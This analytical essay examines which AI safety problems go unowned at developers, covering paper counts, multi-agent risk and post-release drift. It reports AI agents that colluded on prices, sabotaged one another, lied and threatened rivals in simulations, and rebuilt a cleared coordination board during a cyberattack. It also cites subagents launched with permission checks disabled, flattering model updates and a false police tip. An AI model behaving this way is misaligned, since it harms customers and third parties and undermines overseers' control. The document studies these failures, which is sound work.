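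The pattern fits the table well. Human feedback isn't in it, but would score close to zero because it makes models much more helpful to customers. Interpretability is more surprising, since it brings in little money in the short run. Delaney and colleagues thought it might help with hiring, because technical people can recognize good work in the field. They also noticed that most of the papers came from Anthropic and suspected this reflected the company's values and history. That would agree with Halperin's idea that an organization looks after the work its leaders cared about from the start.

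Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out research on systems already in use and on the society around them, so their counts provide no evidence about drift or most societal harm, two of the highest-scoring problems.

The counts are also incomplete. In *IAPS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Stein-Perlman (2024) called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality and can miss valuable work in other forms. In the comments, Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, said the dataset had missed about half of his company's interpretability output. Delaney replied that the missing papers had no suitable keyword in their titles and no link on the company's website. He accepted this as a limitation but did not add the papers, because doing so would have treated the companies inconsistently. The study also counted some informal research updates from Anthropic, because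 Anthropic called them papers on its website, but left out DeepMind blog posts that Conmy considered comparable.

For interpretability, this error barely weakens the prediction, because the missing papers would only make a well-staffed field look better staffed. But the same search also missed DeepMind's work on multi-agent systems, as Delaney and colleagues explained. DeepMind researchers had helped build Melting Pot, a set of tests for traits such as cooperation among agents, and the company had a "Game Theory and Multi-Agent" team. The true figure for multi-agent research was therefore above zero. It is less clear whether anyone owned any of this work as a safety problem, since the team did not describe it in terms of safety or large-scale risk.

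### How the forecasts turned out

Delaney and colleagues also considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it deal with regulation or make its products more useful. They forecast that three neglected fields (model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design) would probably stay neglected without outside help.

They wrongly expected companies to avoid research on model organisms because building deceptive models could alarm the public, encourage regulation and make negligence easier to prove in court. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists an Anthropic paper that tested lie detectors on varied dishonest models, and OpenAI research on how misalignment spreads from a narrow flaw to a model's general behavior. Anthropic also had an Alignment Stress-Testing team under Evan Hubinger, who had led a well-known study of models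 that stayed deceptive after safety training.

Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, noting that Anthropic's researchers had pioneered the method and might continue regardless of the incentives. A commenter on the forum also questioned the argument about regulation. If researchers struggled to produce flawed models, that would be evidence that alignment is easier than people feared, which a company would be glad to publish. One team can also build a model organism without help from another company, so a committed researcher with a budget can own the whole problem. That may matter more than whether the company's lawyers like the research.

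The forecast for multi-agent safety has held up better, though interest in the subject has grown. Google DeepMind published *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), on the risks from groups of AI systems, and in June 2026 it joined several funders in offering up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety. The money is for outside researchers, both independent and academic, who can apply for up to $300,000 or up to $1 million depending on the type of grant, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) describes the company's focus over the previous decade as making individual models more capable, helpful and safe.

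Paying outsiders to study a problem does not give it an owner inside the company. In 2025, Arb Research listed the safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, and none of the team names referred to multi-agent safety. Team names are weak evidence, since people can work on a problem in a team named for something else, but a well-resourced owner would probably have appeared in at least one company's list.

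Safety by design has remained neglected too, and not only in companies. One branch, agent foundations, tries to give mathematical definitions of ideas such as agency and optimization. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations fell from 17.6 percent of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 percent in 2025. The share fell partly because chatbots created demand for research on attacks and safeguards, which made the rest of the field grow, so the number of agent foundations papers may not have fallen as much.

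The decline also raises the question of whether agent foundations deserved more money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, historically one of its main supporters, moved away from the field although it had no chatbot to sell, because it had grown pessimistic about getting significant results in time. If that pessimism was justified, agent foundations was not neglected in Presley and Stinton's sense, because more money would not have helped. Another branch of safety by design, which seeks formal proofs that a system's risk is below a certain level, did get funding, with £59 million from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

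So the low number of papers on safety by design is only weak evidence for the warning signs. The companies may have avoided the field because it conflicted with their core mission, or because they shared the institute's doubts.

### Do universities neglect the same problems?

Universities make a useful comparison because they have no models to launch. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and risks after release, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright.

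Only 4 percent of all the companies' generative AI papers matched, or 67 papers after the researchers divided credit among each paper's authors. At the universities, the share was 6 percent, or 217 papers.

Explanations based on companies, such as launch deadlines and product incentives, can't account for why academics also wrote so little about AI in use. If the companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have published about 93 of these papers instead of 67. That difference is noticeable, but small compared with the thousands of papers on other topics.

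Strauss and colleagues' explanation leaves the companies partly responsible. Professors may neglect research on models in use because the companies keep nearly all the records it requires of what people asked, how the model answered and what went wrong. Strauss and colleagues also blame a concern with existential risk, which they think shaped research first at the companies and later at universities. Counting papers can't separate these causes from a simpler one, that new models are more exciting to study than old ones used in hospitals.

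The results by subject are more informative than the totals. This table shows matching papers as a percentage of each group's generative AI papers.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Behavior, including persuasion and sycophancy | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

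Companies gave accuracy twice the share that universities did, while universities gave misinformation nearly three times the share that companies did. We would expect this from the warning signs, because a model that invents facts is a worse product, whereas one that helps somebody flood the internet with false stories mostly harms other people. Without accuracy, the companies' total falls to about 3 percent and the universities' to about 5 percent, which widens the relative gap between them.

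The last row does not fit the expected pattern. Persuasive or flattering models could harm users while keeping them engaged, so companies should have more reason than universities to avoid the subject, yet the shares are about equal. With only six company papers, one or two more would change the result, and the same is true of misinformation.

The keyword search can undercount or overcount relevant papers. The medical search looked for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper that used different vocabulary. Only 26 percent of the medical matches and 18 percent of the finance matches were about safety or reliability. Many of the others were presumably about how to use AI in those fields, so the totals may exaggerate how much attention the risks received.

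Strauss and colleagues also provide a little evidence on drift. They used two AI models to sort the papers on testing and evaluation, and an estimated 15 to 35 percent dealt substantially with systems after release. The share was similar for companies and universities. If most evaluation research stops at launch in both places, the release gate cannot be the only reason, although academics may be following the methods and data that companies give them.

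### What companies acknowledge

A problem can become an orphan mission only if the company first accepts that the problem matters. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined annual reports, AI policies and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They checked whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, even if it described no response. Thirteen of the top 100 companies developed general-purpose AI.

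Eleven of the thirteen acknowledged that AI could discriminate. Two acknowledged misalignment, meaning that a system acts against human goals or values. One mentioned multi-agent risk, and none mentioned the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI.

Saeri and colleagues used a Delphi study, which surveys experts over several rounds, to judge whether these were the right priorities. The 272 experts estimated that, if organizations carried on as usual, discrimination and misalignment each had about a 39 percent chance of causing severe or catastrophic harm by 2030. They also rated how responsible general-purpose developers were for addressing each risk, giving discrimination 4.6 out of 5 and misalignment 4.9. The difference in acknowledgement therefore has little to do with how important these experts thought the risks were. Companies have had decades to learn how to write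 about discrimination, which is illegal in many settings, and the people who draft annual reports may not know what misalignment is.

More broadly, Saeri and colleagues found no apparent relationship between how responsible a company was for a risk, given its role, and whether it acknowledged that risk. But experts rated general-purpose developers' responsibility at least 4.0 out of 5 for every risk they assessed. With so little variation, a relationship would be hard to detect even if one existed.

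OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because the study sampled only publicly traded companies. Both discuss misalignment at length, so the 15 percent figure does not describe the leading developers as a group. Adding the two would raise the figure to four out of fifteen, or 27 percent. That is still far below the figure for discrimination, but thirteen companies are too few for the exact percentages to matter much.

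Some other results count against the warning signs. Nine of the thirteen developers acknowledged that AI could devalue human creativity, and seven acknowledged environmental harm, though both harms fall largely on people who aren't customers. Only one acknowledged inequality and unemployment, so "societal harm" is probably too broad a category for a single row in the table. Companies already publish sustainability reports and face copyright lawsuits, and such outside pressure may get a harm into company documents even when it has no effect on the product.

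Acknowledging a risk does not show that anyone is working on it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 described some measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk the measure was for, so a reader of their documents usually can't tell whether a problem has an owner.

Discrimination may be the best candidate for an orphan mission in these data. Most of the big listed developers accept that it matters, but Strauss and colleagues concluded that research on ethics and bias now comes only from universities. This is a problem for the six signs, because discrimination should score fairly low on them, given that standard tests for it exist, it affects customers directly and companies have a legal reason to care. The list of signs may leave out something important, such as changing fashions in research. Alternatively, lawyers and product staff may be testing for bias without publishing papers,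 in which case the problem does have an owner.

### Could the work be going on unpublished?

Companies have good reasons to keep some safety research to themselves. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing work on robustness could help attackers, and that publishing research that makes a model both safer and more capable could help competitors. Some researchers also don't want to spend weeks writing a paper.

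Publication counts can be a badly misleading guide to which problems are orphans. Companies filter their models' inputs and outputs every day, but Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database. Counting papers would have put moderation near the top of a list of orphans.

Much public safety work is published outside research papers. According to Arb Research, a large part of OpenAI's appears in its system cards, documents of about 60 pages that accompany its new models. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards from their dataset, and Delaney and colleagues counted only papers.

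Secrecy explains some gaps better than others. A company that has found a defense against jailbreaks may want to hide the details. It has less reason to hide a study of how a market full of AI agents could fail, although it might keep secret a technique that helped its own agents cooperate. The absence of any named team for multi-agent safety is separate evidence, since it doesn't depend on papers. But Arb Research used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry in its review, so it could easily have missed a small internal group.

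### Is it a sensible division of labor?

No company has to work on every safety problem. Arb Research estimated that safety teams make up less than 5 percent of the workforce at each of five large developers, and teams that small have to choose which problems to work on. Company leaders decide how large the teams are, as Krasner would point out, but teams of any size would leave some problems to other people.

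Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* attempts such a division. It describes problems that members of the company's Alignment Science team considered important and hoped the wider research community would take up. Anthropic worked on some of them but lacked the capacity to invest in many others. Multi-agent alignment came last, under "Miscellaneous", because it did not fit the other categories. Publishing the list can be read as good planning, since the company was telling outsiders where their help would be most useful. But an important problem that the company lacks the capacity to invest in is also close to the definition of an orphan mission, at least inside that team.

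For some problems, waiting may be reasonable. The experts in the Delphi study put the chance of severe or catastrophic harm from multi-agent risk at 34 percent, the third-lowest figure among the 23 risks they rated. That is still high, but a company with limited staff could defend working first on dangerous capabilities, which the experts put at 54 percent.

A division of labor between companies and outsiders also requires outsiders to do their part. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) guesses that at most fifty people worldwide work full-time on failures that emerge among many agents. The paper promotes insurance for AI agents and presents insurers as well placed to fill the gap, so a small number suits its argument. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research that connects AI safety with AI ethics, found only six papers on whether systems that are safe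 individually are also safe together. The review covers a narrow slice of the literature, so its count can't measure the whole field. Still, both figures suggest that too few outsiders do this work for companies to leave it to them.

The current division of work is also strange, because assigning problems to whoever was best equipped to study them would probably have produced something closer to the opposite. Delaney and colleagues thought that universities might be especially well suited to interpretability, because improving its methods does not require the largest models and the results make good papers. Yet interpretability was the companies' second-largest category. Research on many agents in commercial use needs data that companies hold, but the 2026 funding call is for people outside them.

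### Are the problems too new to staff?

The history of control research supports a more innocent explanation. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control, and they knew of only one paper anywhere that used the idea explicitly. They thought control research would do little for a company's reputation, and they knew of no relevant regulation. A forum commenter reasonably asked why they hadn't listed control among the fields likely to remain neglected. They had instead forecast some growth, if outside researchers could show that the approach was promising, because they saw no particular reason for companies to avoid it.

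They were right. By 2025, Arb Research listed a control team at Anthropic and a Loss of Control team at Google DeepMind whose work included control. In hindsight, the 2024 figure was zero mostly because the idea was new, and other zeros could have the same explanation.

Multi-agent risk may be at a similar stage. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* notes that most present-day cases involve teams of agents directed by one actor, and that systems in which different actors' agents interact are only beginning to appear. A developer could fairly say it is too early to hire a large team for a danger it can hardly observe yet.

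But the idea is not as new as control was. Researchers published an agenda for cooperation among AI systems in 2020, and the risk had already appeared in financial markets. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions among trading programs helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market. Senior people at the developers have also known about the subject for years. By 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind were on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

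The difference may come from what an owner would have to do. One team can build a control method and test it on one company's model before release. A team for multi-agent risk would often need other companies' agents. It might also need permission from their lawyers, since Delaney and colleagues mention antitrust concerns as one obstacle to joint tests. This explanation fits the warning signs, but comparing two problems can't establish it.

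Newness is a less convincing explanation for drift than for the other problems. Some changes after release need new methods to detect, but a company that already has a test for biological or cyber capabilities can rerun it when it gives a model a new tool. Rerunning the test takes staff time and computing power more than a scientific breakthrough.

The next few years should help show why multi-agent risk lacks an owner. As agents from different companies interact more often, the problem will become easier to observe and harder to dismiss as premature. If developers then set up teams as quickly as they did for control, and give them a say in releases, the problem's immaturity was probably the main reason it had no owner. If they keep funding outsiders while no internal team takes responsibility, the orphan-mission explanation will look much stronger.

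## Who is responsible for risks that arise between AI agents?

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) complain in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that companies develop and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. The paper divides the resulting failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on US driving conventions, where drivers pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, where they pull left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each model followed the rules it had learned, so testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

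Conflict, in the broad sense, occurs when agents with different goals end up with a worse outcome than they could have had by cooperating. In one set of tests, models shared resources such as the fish in a lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time.

Collusion is cooperation between agents that people want to compete with each other. In 2017, many German gas stations adopted software that adjusted prices automatically. Profit margins rose by 28 percent in markets with two competitors, which suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut each other. A station owner who tested the software would probably have considered the higher margins a success.

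Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents will be better at pursuing the goals that cause them. If so, ordinary product work may fix much of the miscoordination, while conflict and collusion are more likely to need a separate owner.

### A consultancy and a software team made of agents

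*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) tested whether good behavior in one agent carries over to a group by giving the same 12 tasks to single agents and to groups running on the same model. Five of the paper's eight authors worked at Anthropic.

Ten tasks took place in a simulated consultancy, where a client wanted a proposal for a goal such as raising profits or cutting costs. Each task drew on a major enforcement action by a different US federal agency. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted to grow, as Countrywide Financial had once done through discriminatory lending. In the group version, agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern emailed one another, and one of them wrote the proposal. In the single-agent version, one agent received the list of roles and had to imagine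 the discussion before writing the proposal.

The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a manager agent divided the work and coding agents approved each other's contributions. One was to recommend news articles that would get the most views, using data in which false stories tended to be more popular. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

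A language model scored the consultancy's proposals for usefulness on six criteria from a consulting competition, and for alignment on eight criteria adapted from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. For the software tasks, Shen and colleagues instead ran the code and measured usefulness by views or cost per patient, and alignment by the share of false stories or missed sepsis cases.

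The table shows the group's average score minus the single agent's, with both scored from 0 to 1. A negative alignment figure means the group behaved worse.

| Setting | Usefulness, Opus 4.1 | Alignment, Opus 4.1 | Usefulness, Opus 4.5 | Alignment, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

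With Claude Opus 4.1, groups were more useful and less aligned than single agents in all three settings. Refusals explain some of the difference in the consultancy, because single agents refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect alignment score, but excluding refusals only reduced the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale. Human raters also judged 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a group or a single agent had written them. They gave groups an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72, which is still a large gap, though smaller than the model grader found.

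The transcripts contain a possible explanation. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, usually ignored them and then stopped emailing the agents who objected. On the software team, reviewers tended to approve work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may make agents less careful, since each one assumes that alignment is somebody else's responsibility. That closely resembles an orphan mission, although comparing a group of language models to a company of people is only an analogy.

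The study shows that the gap can occur, but it gives little evidence of how often it does in practice. Shen and colleagues designed the tasks to make profit and ethics clash, and the tasks covered only two kinds of work. The human raters were crowdworkers with no special expertise in ethics. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar gap, but OpenAI's models did not consistently show one. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a group, and groups running on GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format.

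The newer Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap between single agents and groups in two settings. In the news task, their behavior improved by the same amount, so the gap didn't change. A developer therefore can't safely infer how a group will behave from how one agent behaves, and somebody has to test the group.

### Which teams would have to act?

Suppose a developer wanted to fix the consultancy. The people who train the model could reward agents for passing on ethical concerns. The product team, which designs the system that divides the work, could make sure every agent receives the rules with its assignment. Security staff would need to monitor the group as a whole, because a harmful plan may not be visible in any one agent's records. Policy staff could write rules for customers who assemble their own groups of agents. No team could do all of this alone, and each has other work that its managers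 probably measure more closely.

Some of the fixes also conflict with each other. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports that OpenAI believed training models to work as subagents, which take orders from a coordinating agent, had made them too ready to defer to other agents. Anthropic had the opposite problem. It trained Claude to resist exploitation by hostile agents, and Claude then lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened its rivals in a simulated business competition. Someone needs authority over both cooperation and resistance to manipulation, because a team responsible only for the first could easily make collusion worse, and a team responsible only for the second could cause more conflict.

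Inside one company, a chief executive could give somebody authority over the risks between its agents. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) covers this case in a separate chapter, on agents under "singular governance". When one company's purchasing agent negotiates with another company's sales agent, no executive is in charge of both. Each developer can test its own agent but might not have access to the other's. The business that brings the agents together might be the first to see a problem, but it can't retrain either model.

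### What the 2026 incidents show about responsibility

Anderson reviewed three incidents in which groups of agents caused harm or tried to. OpenAI agents coordinated during a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic agents coordinated across test runs that the UK AI Security Institute had meant to keep separate. A hacking group used a team of Claude agents for espionage.

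He doesn't name a team that should have prevented any of them. His criticisms apply to several parts of a developer: training that encourages deference, evaluations that don't measure how groups behave, and monitoring that examines agents one at a time. The OpenAI case hints that nobody was watching for this kind of problem. The company cleared the message board the agents were using to coordinate, without recognizing what it was, and the agents later set it up again.

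The incident doesn't show what OpenAI's normal monitoring would have missed, because OpenAI had deliberately turned it off for the evaluations that led to the attack. Anderson calls some of his conclusions speculative because outside investigations were still under way. He also works for an organization that promotes research on cooperation among AI systems, so he could be expected to emphasize the part that groups played.

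### Do release gates cover interactions?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a risk assessment that begins with "capability evaluations of individual models". The evaluations under its safety framework cover chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and alignment. The card's section on multi-agent tests is in the capabilities chapter, next to results for coding and web searches. The chapters on alignment and agent safety have no section devoted to groups of agents. Customers can use the multi-agent tests to judge whether a team of agents is useful, but the tests don't appear to be a condition for release.

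Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports that cover all its models together, so they would be a natural place to consider interactions. Anderson considered the August 2026 report generally thoughtful but thought it underestimated the risk that many agents would go wrong at the same time. The only other multi-agent evaluation he had found in any developer's system cards was Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition.

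OpenAI strengthened its safety checks after the Hugging Face incident. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it now runs alignment evaluations that can block a model from internal use. It also monitors Astra for misaligned behavior whenever the model uses tools, in both internal and customer use. For internal use, the monitoring system can page staff who have the power to stop the work. This is much closer to ownership of the problem than a research paper would be, because the people involved can delay other people's work.

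It is less clear whether these gates examine interactions between agents. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI highlighted a new test based on the incident, which checks whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. As OpenAI describes it, the test measures how one model behaves. That is the right fix if individual agents caused the attack by exceeding their permissions, but it is incomplete if the agents also encouraged each other.

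Monitoring can catch some problems that a gate misses. Anthropic reported that monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 inside the company found very rare cases in which the model launched subagents with permission checks disabled. So at least one developer's monitoring already detects some interactions between agents.

### Developers' own research

Developers have started to study multi-agent risk themselves, which is the strongest evidence against calling it an orphan. Researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic co-wrote Hammond et al. (2025), and the study of AI organizations came largely from Anthropic. In August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangers in the company's most advanced models, published *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, a series of experiments on conflict, collusion and shared mistakes.

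In one experiment, three copies of a model each had to convert the same software to a different programming language, without knowing at first that the others existed. The copies soon began sabotaging one another. Over 120 episodes per model, 98 percent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most of those with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

Another experiment reproduced the gas station problem. Three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched prices to the penny after the researchers removed all direct communication.

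Anthropic has also acted on a finding of this kind at least once. Anderson reports that after Claude behaved ruthlessly in the simulated business competition, the company left the training it blamed out of the next model, Opus 4.8, and the behavior disappeared. Somebody noticed a problem between agents and had enough influence to get a product changed, which is most of what an owner does, even if no public document gives that person a title.

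Evidence from hiring and funding is weaker. Anderson doesn't mention a team at any developer that is responsible for multi-agent safety, and neither the 2025 lists of safety teams nor Google DeepMind's funding for outside researchers is evidence of one.

### Would well-aligned agents be enough?

Perhaps multi-agent risk doesn't need an owner of its own. If every agent reliably did what its user wanted, it would warn the user about a dangerous situation and help negotiate a way out. On this view, alignment teams already own most of the problem.

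Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, challenged this view in 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He imagined companies automating their management to keep up with competitors. The automated companies come to trade mostly with each other, and humans can no longer understand or stop them. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive. No single company or AI system causes the disaster, and correcting one of them wouldn't prevent it, because competition would push the others along the same path. Critch recommended reducing the competitive pressure as well as aligning the agents.

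Critics replied that the machines in this story are simply misaligned. They argued that a company that served its shareholders would not let them die, and that an honest AI manager would tell the board what was happening. Governments would also have well-aligned AI advisers, and they have regulated companies over much smaller dangers. Some added that aligned systems could work out how to cooperate once they were clever enough, so human researchers should focus on aligning them.

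Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. A board might start with an AI manager that checks in regularly, find that the check-ins slow the company down, and tell it to stop. Every board might wish the others would slow down, but none could risk going first. The manager would be obeying instructions throughout. His critics thought a manager that drifted so far from what the board really wanted was a clear case of misalignment, so the dispute is partly about what counts as misalignment.

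The recent evidence partly supports both sides. Opus 4.5 closed most of the gap in two of Shen's three settings, and Mythos 5 nearly always made peace, so better models seem to remove some failures between agents. Anderson also notes that the OpenAI agents probably wouldn't have found the message board if they hadn't already been looking for ways to cheat. The pricing experiment is harder for the critics to explain. Each agent pursued the profit it had been told to pursue, and its success would have meant higher prices for customers. An agent could refuse to collude on legal or ethical grounds, but its developer would first have to decide that it should, and then test it against competitors. Even if alignment is most of the solution, someone still has to check that it works when agents interact in groups.

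### Unassigned, under-resourced or newly adopted?

Within a single company, multi-agent risk seems to have been adopted recently as a research subject, most clearly at Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell whether the work is under-resourced, because Anthropic hasn't said how many people or how much computing power it devotes to it. No one seems to have been given the authority yet to hold back a product because its agents behave badly together. OpenAI's new evaluations could provide that authority if they cover groups of agents.

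Responsibility is even less settled when the agents come from different companies. No developer controls the other's agents, and none has publicly accepted responsibility for what happens when they interact. Hammond and colleagues listed moral and legal responsibility for the resulting harms as a question that still needed research.

One warning sign, the lack of a clear measure before release, has weakened since the 2024 paper counts. Multi-agent risk got a full point for it, but half a point would be fairer now that Anthropic can count how often its agents make peace, fix prices or sabotage each other. A company could make release depend on those results if an executive gave someone the authority to enforce the rule.

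## Who is responsible for how a model behaves after release?

A model that passes every check at launch can behave differently a month later. This post-deployment drift has three main sources. The developer may retrain the model or change the software around it. Users may use the model in ways nobody tested. And the model may behave worse late in a long conversation, or once it has stored memories about the user.

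Given how developers usually divide their work, different people would notice and fix each of these.

| Source of drift | Who would probably notice | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer retrains the model | Post-training staff, if they test for the right behavior; otherwise users | Post-training staff |
| Developer alters the surrounding software | Users, then engineers | Product and infrastructure engineers |
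| People use the model in new ways | Product staff and business customers; enforcement staff if the use breaks a rule | Post-training, product and policy staff |
| Long conversations or stored memory | The user, people close to the user, or researchers who can read whole conversations | Post-training staff and the engineers who build the memory feature |

Users appear in most rows of the middle column, although they have no authority over the model. The companies' own accounts of past failures show how much depends on users.

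### A flattering update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users too much. It also endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI described how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model during training for the kind of answer users marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

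Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of personality and of skills such as math and coding, and the results generally looked good. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm from malicious users. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and the company was researching emotional reliance.

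Some of the experts who test each new model said this one felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable numbers over the testers' impressions. It wrote that "we decided to launch the model" without naming the person or team responsible. The testers were responsible for noticing problems but evidently couldn't stop a launch on their own.

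OpenAI fixed the problem quickly. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised afterward to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when users liked the model and the only evidence against it was testers' judgment. It also began adding tests for flattery to its launch process. If OpenAI has kept that promise, someone there now has the authority to act on a kind of drift that testers could previously only report. But the company made the promise a week after the failure, and a launch that testers had stopped would be better evidence of that authority.

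### Faults that took weeks to find

A model's answers can get worse even if nobody retrains it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the computer systems that run Claude, which degraded its answers in August and September 2025. One, a routing error that began on August 5, initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The other two were a server misconfiguration that corrupted some answers and a bug in the software that prepares Claude to run on Google's chips.

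Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It did not start investigating until late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it had identified the causes by September 12, more than five weeks after the first fault appeared.

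Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which can hide them from a test. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy controls added to the delay by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Those controls protect customers, so the fastest way to detect drift isn't necessarily the best one.

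Anthropic had promised more sensitive evaluations in more places, but in spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, its programming tool, had become less capable. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

In one change, Anthropic deliberately reduced how much Claude reasons by default, then reversed the decision after customers objected. Another was a bug that made Claude repeatedly lose the record of its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the company's own staff, and it lasted 15 days. The last was an instruction to keep answers short, which passed weeks of testing before one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3 percent drop. Anthropic now says it will run a broad set of evaluations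 on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

All these faults made Claude less useful rather than dangerous, and programmers complain loudly when a tool they pay for stops working well. Users are much less likely to report that a model has become slightly more willing to agree with them or to help with something harmful. That kind of drift could last longer than these faults did unless the developer tests for it.

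### Long conversations and stored memory

A test that started a new conversation each time would not have revealed the bug in idle sessions, and some safety problems are hard to find for the same reason. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the flattering update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It later added that stored memories had made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

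*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary, cites Rolling Stone's stories of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. This was happening before the GPT-4o update, but according to the commentary, the update made it much worse. The stories are anecdotes, and the commentator did not know how often such cases occur.

When a chatbot has encouraged someone's false beliefs for weeks, that person is badly placed to notice the problem. Friends might notice a change in the person but usually can't see the conversation. The developer may have the records, but somebody there would have to study whole conversations as well as single answers. Outside researchers can't easily do this because, as Strauss and colleagues complained, the companies hold nearly all the data. Fixing the problem could also require two teams, one to train the model to keep disagreeing when it should and another to change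 what the memory feature stores.

### Uses that nobody planned for

The flattery episode also made OpenAI recognize how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company had seen less of this even a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus. These users were not breaking any rules, so enforcement staff had little reason to look at them. Product staff could have spotted the trend, but they might have seen it as a sign of success.

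A developer can also be surprised by its own use of a model. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where Claude filled in the tip form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

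The tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators, so they could not raise the alarm. Anthropic discovered this on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

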